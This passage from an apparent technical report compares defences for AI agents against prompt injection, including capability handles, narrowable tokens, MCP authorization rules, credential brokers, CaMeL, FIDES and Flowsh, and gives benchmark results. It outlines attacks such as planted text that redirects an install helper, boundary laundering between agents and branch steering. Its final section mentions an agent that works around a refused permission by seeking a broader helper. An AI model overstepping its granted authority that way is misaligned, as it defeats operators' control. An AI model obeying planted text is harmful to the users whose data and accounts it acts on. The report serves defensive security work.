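But limiting permissions does not solve the shop's problem, because an agent that has to change the account needs permission to do so. The framework also runs every tool without asking the user unless the developer arranges otherwise, according to the same Microsoft guidance, so a developer who never reads the guidance gets an agent that acts on any well-formed call.

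Framework makers could change that default without knowing anyone's bank details. A framework could block any tool that moves money or alters records until the developer supplies a rule for it or explicitly chooses to go without one. npm's new default for install scripts works similarly. Some developers would approve everything to get their application working, but they would at least have made the choice.

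According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documentation, a person must now confirm certain actions, such as creating a refund or sending money, in Stripe's dashboard when an agent acts with that person's credentials. The requirement depends on the action as well as the tool, because one general tool handles refunds along with many harmless changes. From December 2026, Stripe's MCP server also rejects full-access keys and restricted keys that lack a tag identifying them as an agent's.

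Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* also says that agent-tagged keys come with default approval rules for refunds, cancelled subscriptions and outbound payments. These measures cover Stripe's remote service, so they do not contradict the June audit of its public toolkit. They show that a payment company can choose safer defaults without knowing each customer's business. The person reviewing a refund still has to notice that it is too large, and may rely on the same false evidence as the agent.

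A newer version of Microsoft's guidance directs developers to FIDES, opt-in software that labels data and enforces rules about where the data may go.

### What audits and laboratory tests leave out

An audit of source code can show what a framework does by default, but not how many companies have added their own checks. Two companies may use the same version of LangChain, one with strict controls around every payment and the other with none. Neither Mellafe Zuvic nor *Delegation Without Trust* counted how many deployments had added checks.

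The nearest available count covers a more basic protection, authentication. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, more than 40% of which offered tools without requiring callers to prove their identity. All 119 servers it tested with OAuth, a common system for granting access, had at least one authentication flaw. But a server that identifies its callers correctly may still not check whether a particular call is allowed, and some public tools don't need to know who is calling.

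Laboratory tests don't measure how often attacks occur or how often they reach the right agent. Zhang and colleagues paired each attack with a task that would make the agent read it and face the relevant decision. An attacker who plants text in a real dispute or document usually cannot arrange such a pairing. The reported rates therefore apply only to attacks that reach an agent working on a suitable task.

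The tests also lag behind the models. Mellafe Zuvic's results date from June 2026. Zhang and colleagues published in November but used older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. *INFUSE* includes GPT-5.4 but came out before the newest releases. There do not seem to be comparable rates yet for the strongest models of December 2026. Newer models may do better. In the Amazon study, attacks succeeded in 20.6% of runs against Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.1% against Sonnet 4.5. Even if the rate fell, the framework would still not check the calls that models get wrong.

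Most of these experiments also end once a tool accepts a call. But a permitted installation can still run an outsider's code, as the attacks on Nx and Cline showed. A check in the agent framework covers only the agent's request. Controlling what happens next requires limits in the helper itself or in the request.

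## Designs that pass narrow authority with each request

An agent's request to an installer usually consists of names, such as a folder and a package, and the installer acts on them with its own authority. Some designs instead send a narrow permission with the request. Others record where each name came from and check that record before the installer acts.

### One install request, three helpers

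Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a charting package to one project. The agent can write to all of the developer's projects but has no internet access, so it calls an install helper. The helper can write anywhere on the machine, connect to any site and publish packages with the developer's registry credentials.

The simplest helper accepts a folder name and a package name, then acts with its full authority. If planted text makes the agent name the wrong folder, the helper changes that folder. If the operator has allowed the package's install script to run, the script also runs with the helper's authority.

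Another helper drops to the agent's permissions before it starts, as apps did under IPC Inspection on Android. It can't change system files, but it can still change the developer's other projects, because the agent can. It also can't download the package, so the operator has to restore some network access and decide how much, which brings back part of the original problem.

A helper that works with handles starts with no access to files or the network. Each request includes two handles, which are capabilities in Hardy's sense. One lets the helper read and write the project's folder, and the other lets it download packages from a registry. Changing a name in the request can't redirect the helper to another folder, because a request can specify a folder only with a handle.

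| Unintended action | Helper that takes names | Helper that drops to the agent's permissions | Helper with two handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change system files | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Change the developer's other projects | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Publish a package as the developer | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Upload project files to an outsider's server | Possible | Depends on the restored network access | Impossible |
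| Damage the project itself | Possible | Possible | Possible |

These results follow from the permissions in the example, provided that the operating system enforces them. They also assume that the agent has a handle for only this project. If the agent had a handle for every project, planted text could make it pass the wrong handle. The agent framework should therefore obtain a single folder handle when the developer starts the task.

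The package is still identified only by name, so planted text can substitute the name of a malicious one. That package could delete the project's files, alter its code or read a password that the developer left in the folder. It couldn't upload the password to its author's server, but any code it altered would run with the developer's permissions when the developer later ran the project, and would reach other people if a build server published it.

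A narrower handle could give the helper write access only to the folder for dependencies and the files that list them. This would protect the project's own source code during installation, but it would help only a little because the project will eventually run the package's code.

### Handing over an open file

Unix systems already have something close to a handle. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. The program can send the open file to another program on the same machine, which can then use it even if it lacks permission to open the file by name.

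Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) uses a word processor to explain the difference. When a user picks a document in a file dialog, the operating system usually gives the word processor the file's name. The word processor can then try to open any other file by name, and the system will check only whether the user has access. If the system opened the document itself and passed on a handle, the word processor could damage that document but no others. The user would see the same dialog and answer no extra questions.

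Desktop portals on Linux work much like this. A sandboxed application requests a file from the portal, which shows a dialog outside the sandbox. When the user chooses a file, the application gets access to it.

Passing an open file doesn't help if the recipient can still open everything else by name. Capsicum, a framework for the Unix-like system FreeBSD, removes that ability. Once a program enters "capability mode", it can use only the files and connections it already has open, any others it is given, and files inside folders it has a handle to. A handle can also allow reading but not writing. An install helper in this mode, given a handle to the project's folder, could unpack a package there but couldn't open the developer's other projects.

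Like file converters, installers open many other things by name, such as settings, a shared download store and a compiler, and they fail if they can't. In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues showed that developers can convert some existing software. They extended Unix's programming interface instead of replacing it, and adapted several standard FreeBSD utilities and the Chromium web browser. This is good evidence that conversion is practical when a program's source code is available, but an installer also starts other people's programs, which may not have been converted.

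A sandbox is a compromise that takes less work. The operator can make the project's folder appear inside the sandbox under its usual name and leave everything else out. The installer still uses names, but every name now refers to something the operator has granted. This is less precise than passing handles, and the operator needs a separate sandbox for each request.

Portals suit word processors better than they suit agents. A person who edits a document chooses it in a dialog, but an agent may open hundreds of files without anyone choosing them. The developer can instead pick the project's folder once, at the start, but if they pick the folder that contains all their work, the resulting handle covers all of it.

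Programs on different machines can pass each other unguessable web addresses, though they can't pass open files. In *Web-key*, Close calculates how long such an address needs to be. If each address has 64 random bits, and a site has issued fewer than a million of them and can answer a thousand requests a second, an attacker would have to guess constantly for 292 years to have an even chance of finding one.

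A secret address is more likely to be leaked than guessed. Browsers have often sent websites the address of the page a visitor came from, which could expose a secret address. Agents add another route, because an address in a tool result becomes part of the text the model reads, and planted text could cause the model to repeat it elsewhere. The agent framework can store the address and show the model only a label such as "project folder".

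### Tokens that a holder can narrow

A token is data that a program presents to a service to show what the program may do. An agent with an ordinary token may have to pass on all its own permissions or ask the issuing service for a narrower token. A macaroon is a token that any holder can narrow without asking the issuer, but only the issuer can widen it.

Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text to produce a signature. Nobody can work backwards from the signature to the key. As *CAPMAS* (2026), a proposal for delegation between agents, explains, the first signature uses a secret that only the issuer has, and each later one builds on the signature before it:

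- sig₀ = HMAC(issuer's secret, token's identifier)
- sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, first restriction)
- sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, second restriction)

Each holder passes on the identifier, the restrictions and the newest signature, but not the earlier signatures. The issuer can recalculate the whole chain from its secret and compare the result with the signature it receives. To remove the second restriction, a holder would need sig₁, which they cannot work out from sig₂.

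In the install example, the registry could issue the agent framework a token for downloading packages. Before the agent passed the token to the helper, the framework would restrict it to the charting package and make it expire after ten minutes. A malicious script that stole the token could download the charting package again, but it couldn't download other packages or publish any.

OAuth, the most widely used system for granting access between online services, instead has a server exchange one token for another. *CAPMAS* points out that this requires a network request at every step of delegation. *AIP* (2026), a rival proposal, adds that the new token keeps no record of the original chain of authorization. But *AIP* still recommends OAuth where a person grants access to a single service, because OAuth software is mature and widely available.

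Macaroons suit a single organisation best, because any service that checks them needs the issuer's secret and could use it to create new ones. Biscuit, a similar kind of token, avoids this by using public-key signatures, which a service can check but not create.

Someone also has to choose the restrictions, because a token's signature guarantees only that later holders can't remove them. If planted text has already changed the package name, the framework may issue a narrow token for the wrong package. *CAPMAS* uses a trained model to infer the necessary permissions from a plain-language request, which saves work but makes the grant depend on how accurately the model infers them.

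### MCP's rules for tokens

The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, bases its authorization on OAuth. The protocol's security guidance describes a confused deputy in which an MCP server connects many agents to an outside service and uses one fixed identity with that service, whichever agent sent the request.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that can occur after a user approves an MCP server and the outside service remembers the approval. A hostile client registers with the server and gets the user to follow a link. The outside service checks only the server's identity, so it relies on the user's earlier consent and skips the consent page. The hostile client chooses who receives the access, and so gains access to the user's account.

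The server can fix this by asking each user for consent separately for each client. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must name the client, the permissions and the address that will receive the token. MCP has also deprecated the form of registration that made the attack easy, but servers that still support it remain exposed unless they have the other protections.

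Two further rules limit where a token can be used. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that was not issued specifically for it, so an install helper would refuse a token meant for the developer's calendar. A server also must not pass its client's token on to another service. If the install helper needs access to a private registry, it must obtain a separate token from the registry's own authorization service.

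The ban on forwarding prevents a registry from relying on a token check that the helper never made. It also keeps the registry's logs accurate, because requests from the helper appear under the helper's token. But the registry has no direct evidence of which agent made the request. The helper is again using its own token for someone else's request, so it must itself check whether that agent is allowed to have that package in that project.

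MCP leaves this check to developers. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) lists agent identity, authorization of each request, delegation and audit among the things the specification doesn't cover. Tigera sells security software, but the token rules support its point, because a token can be valid for the right server without specifying which folder the helper may change.

Many install helpers may not use these tokens at all. Under the previous version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), authorization was optional, and servers that communicated with a local program through standard input and output were supposed to take credentials from their environment. A helper on a developer's laptop often gets its credentials this way, which makes them ambient authority.

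The current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls gives the client a handle, such as a shopping cart's identifier, and the client returns it as an ordinary argument. A handle resembles a capability but isn't one. Servers must not accept possession of it as proof of identity and should, according to the guidance, tie it to the user. Tying it to the user protects users if a handle leaks through a model's text, but one agent could still act on the handle of another agent working for the same user.

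### Helpers that keep the credentials

A malicious package can still steal a narrow token. Another design keeps credentials in a separate program, called a broker, which performs each operation and returns only the result, so the agent and the installer never see the credentials.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes such a broker for web requests and remote logins. Agents commonly receive keys through files or environment variables, which lets them reveal a key as well as use it. *CapSeal* instead gives the agent permission to request certain actions. The broker checks that a request has the permitted form, adds the key, carries out the action and records it. It also ties permissions to one session so that nobody can replay them in another.

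In the install example, a broker could hold the credential for the company's private registry and offer only one operation, downloading a named package. A malicious package's install script would then find no registry credential to steal. Such credentials are a major target of attacks like Shai-Hulud.

However, the broker is also a privileged helper and can become a confused deputy. If it can publish packages as well as download them, planted text can make an agent ask it to publish one, and the broker will supply the credential. The broker gives better protection when it allows fewer operations and checks their targets more carefully. Developers must define each operation, which takes more work than giving an agent a key.

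Jin and colleagues built a prototype and planned an evaluation covering planted instructions and the misuse of tools and remote logins. The plan is not yet evidence that the prototype meets their security goals, which depend on conditions such as a trustworthy broker. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that agent software still handles secrets in improvised ways, without standard practices.

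### A valid token for something nobody asked for

Handles, tokens and brokers all establish that a request is permitted, but not that the user wanted it. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a document. Hidden text in the document makes the agent change a customer's email address and reset the password, even though every credential involved is narrow, short-lived and valid.

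Kale proposes that the agent framework, not the model, should sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for. Each tool would compare its own operation with the record and refuse if they differed. For important changes, the agent would prepare a draft, and a separate tool would check it before making the change.

This would stop the password reset, because a summary doesn't require one. It works less well for open-ended tasks. An agent asked to "make the tests pass" may need packages that nobody could list in advance. And if the signed record permits the agent to install a package but doesn't specify which, planted text can still determine which one it installs.

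*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that a person sign the limits of the agent's task and approve individual actions from another device. Hardware would hold the agent's keys so that nobody could copy them. A person's signature is better evidence of consent than a framework's inference, but signing takes time, and the person has to understand what they are signing.

Provenance tracking needs no such record of the user's wishes, because it checks where each part of a request came from.

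### CaMeL and FIDES, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, assigns planning to a model that never reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. It applies to the install example, in which the developer has asked the agent to install the charting package that a project's README file recommends.

1. A privileged model reads the developer's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the README. It writes a short program that reads the file, extracts the package name and calls the install helper.
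2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the README's text in a variable that the privileged model cannot see.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the text and returns a package name.
4. The interpreter records that this name came from the README.
5. Before it calls the install helper, the interpreter checks the arguments and their sources against a policy.

Planted text in the README can't make the agent upload a file, because the program contains no upload step, but it can make the quarantined model return the name of a malicious package. The policy in the last step has to guard against that, for example by accepting a package name only from the developer or an approved list. Without such a policy, CaMeL protects the sequence of actions but not their arguments.

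*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model see trusted results as it works. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one showing whether the data is trusted and the other listing who may read it. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read it.

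When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also ask a quarantined model about the contents, and can require an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. If the planning model reads the contents directly, the whole conversation becomes untrusted.

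FIDES checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. A typical policy permits an important action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and permits sending data only if every recipient may read it. A policy can also set a different rule for each argument. For an installation, an operator could require a trusted folder and package name but allow an untrusted description in the project's notes.

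FIDES tracks direct data flows, but not everything that someone could learn from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block too much ordinary work, the same trade-off as in the region calculus. A yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document can also influence an important action if the policy allows it. The document's author can then choose between two outcomes but can't write a new instruction.

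### What the defences cost on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark that Ji and colleagues used for SEAgent, has 97 ordinary tasks and 70 tools across four simulated settings. Costa and colleagues paired each task with planted instructions and ran the tests with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. FIDES allowed 21 without its policy checks and none with them.

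The last result excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successful, which the researchers inspected and reclassified as harmless or wrongly scored. They had also labelled every field in which AgentDojo plants an attack as untrusted. The result therefore shows that FIDES enforces correct labels, but it doesn't show that an operator would know in advance which fields to distrust.

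The defence also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables recovered much of the task performance lost with policy checks alone, except in the travel tasks, where the checks rarely interfered and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. OpenAI's stronger o1 model raised FIDES's travel result to 68%. Other failures were intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

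*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Zhang and colleagues measured a far lower rate on their own tasks, which depended on evidence in untrusted documents and so gave the agent more reason to act on text that CaMeL treats as untrusted. A completion rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on other kinds of work.

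Tallam and Miller also list drawbacks that a completion rate doesn't measure. CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, and someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. It trusts the user's first message completely. Secrets can also leak indirectly, for instance through the number of times a program repeats a visible action. Tallam and Miller suggest milder checks for reading data and stricter ones for irreversible actions, which would let more tasks through but weaken the guarantee.

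### When the helper is another agent

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent sends work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL. Text planted in the database reached the coordinating agent as untrusted data, and that agent's program inserted it into the instruction for the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole instruction as trusted and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

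An install helper that is itself an agent would have the same weakness if the first agent copied part of a README into its request. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask, any such system with two or more agents and one untrusted tool can fail this way.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool result, and separate variables, which hold everything else and keep its provenance. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction. For example, it would receive an instruction to install the named package, but the name itself would stay in a variable.

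The researchers tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked runs for each model and defence. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to zero, while no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt to a model have succeeded against every leading model tested.

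On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Stronger models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions, though they also need the protection less on this benchmark.

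None of these tests applied policies to arguments. They measured only whether planted text could add new actions, so a malicious package name in a permitted installation would not have counted as a failure of the defence.

### Choosing a branch that the plan already contains

Planted text can also cause harm without adding an action. If a plan has two branches, someone who controls the data that decides between them can choose the worse one, which is another case of implicit designation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identified this problem, "branch steering", in a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. For example, the agent could carry out a planned step by clicking an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

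Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues tested branch steering attacks in 74 configurations (*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, 2026). The attacks succeeded in 90.5% of cases against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the CaMeL version, so separating the two models gave almost no protection against them.

The researchers then added limits to each branch before the agent read any untrusted data. A branch could act only on certain destinations and use only certain values. With their system, COBRA, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, and agents still completed 97% of ordinary tasks. The researchers designed both the benchmark and the defence, so this is weaker evidence than independent tests would provide, but it still supports combining provenance with narrow authority. For example, an install plan could have one branch for each version of a project, with every branch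 restricted to the same folder and a short list of packages.

### Checking what an installation actually did

CaMeL and FIDES check a tool call before it runs, which works if the call shows what will happen. An install command shows very little, because its effects depend on the package. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies provenance tracking to the command line by watching each command's effects.

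*Flowsh* runs a command in a sandbox and records which files it reads and which sites it contacts. When the command reads less trusted or more confidential data, its label changes to match. The command writes to a temporary layer, so the real files stay unchanged until it ends and *Flowsh* has checked the policy. If a change breaks the policy, the user can accept or reject all the command's changes together. Network requests can't be undone, so *Flowsh* checks each one before it leaves.

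The paper's example closely resembles the install request. An agent compares a confidential design with published research, and text planted in one of the published papers makes it install and run a malicious package. *Flowsh* warns the user that the package would change protected files and could send the confidential design to an outsider, whereas an ordinary approval request shows only the command. Labels stay attached to files between sessions, so untrusted text is still labeled untrusted if the agent saves it and reads it the next day.

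Kim and colleagues compared *Flowsh* with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On 17 office-style tasks, *Flowsh* needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. When *Flowsh* was set to block unsafe actions without asking anyone, none of 19 attacks succeeded, even under the assumption that the attacker fully controlled the model's output.

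This is the most relevant evidence for installers, but 19 attacks is a small sample, and an installation that satisfies the policy can still damage the project. For example, if the developer types the name of a package whose publisher has just lost control of it, the request is trusted. *Flowsh* would reject the installation only if a rule treated the package's contents as untrusted.

### Broad grants and broken tasks

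In all of these designs, a person eventually has to grant some permission, and may grant too much. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The declining attention is a weakness, but the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably legitimate.

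Software can make the problem worse by asking for more permissions than it needs. Under the November 2025 version of MCP, if a server doesn't specify which permissions a request requires, the client asks for every permission the server lists. The list is supposed to contain only basic permissions, but a careless developer can put every permission in it.

The best way to grant authority is to derive it from a choice the user already makes. A developer has to tell the agent which project to work on, and the framework can turn that choice into a folder handle without asking again. Systems such as *Flowsh* can then ask the user only about exceptions and describe their effects. Neither method helps a developer who always starts the agent in a folder containing every project.

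Grants can also be too narrow. An install helper with handles only to the project and the registry will sometimes fail, because some packages need a compiler outside the project or download files from another site. The helper can report the missing resource and let the operator grant access to that resource alone. Similarly, an MCP server can refuse a request and list the permissions the request needs, and the client can then ask the user for them.

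Passing narrow authority with each request only works if the agent accepts a refusal. As the OpenAI incident showed, an agent that tries to work around every missing permission may look for another helper with broader authority. Operators therefore have to apply the same limits to every helper the agent can reach, including those that no task should need.
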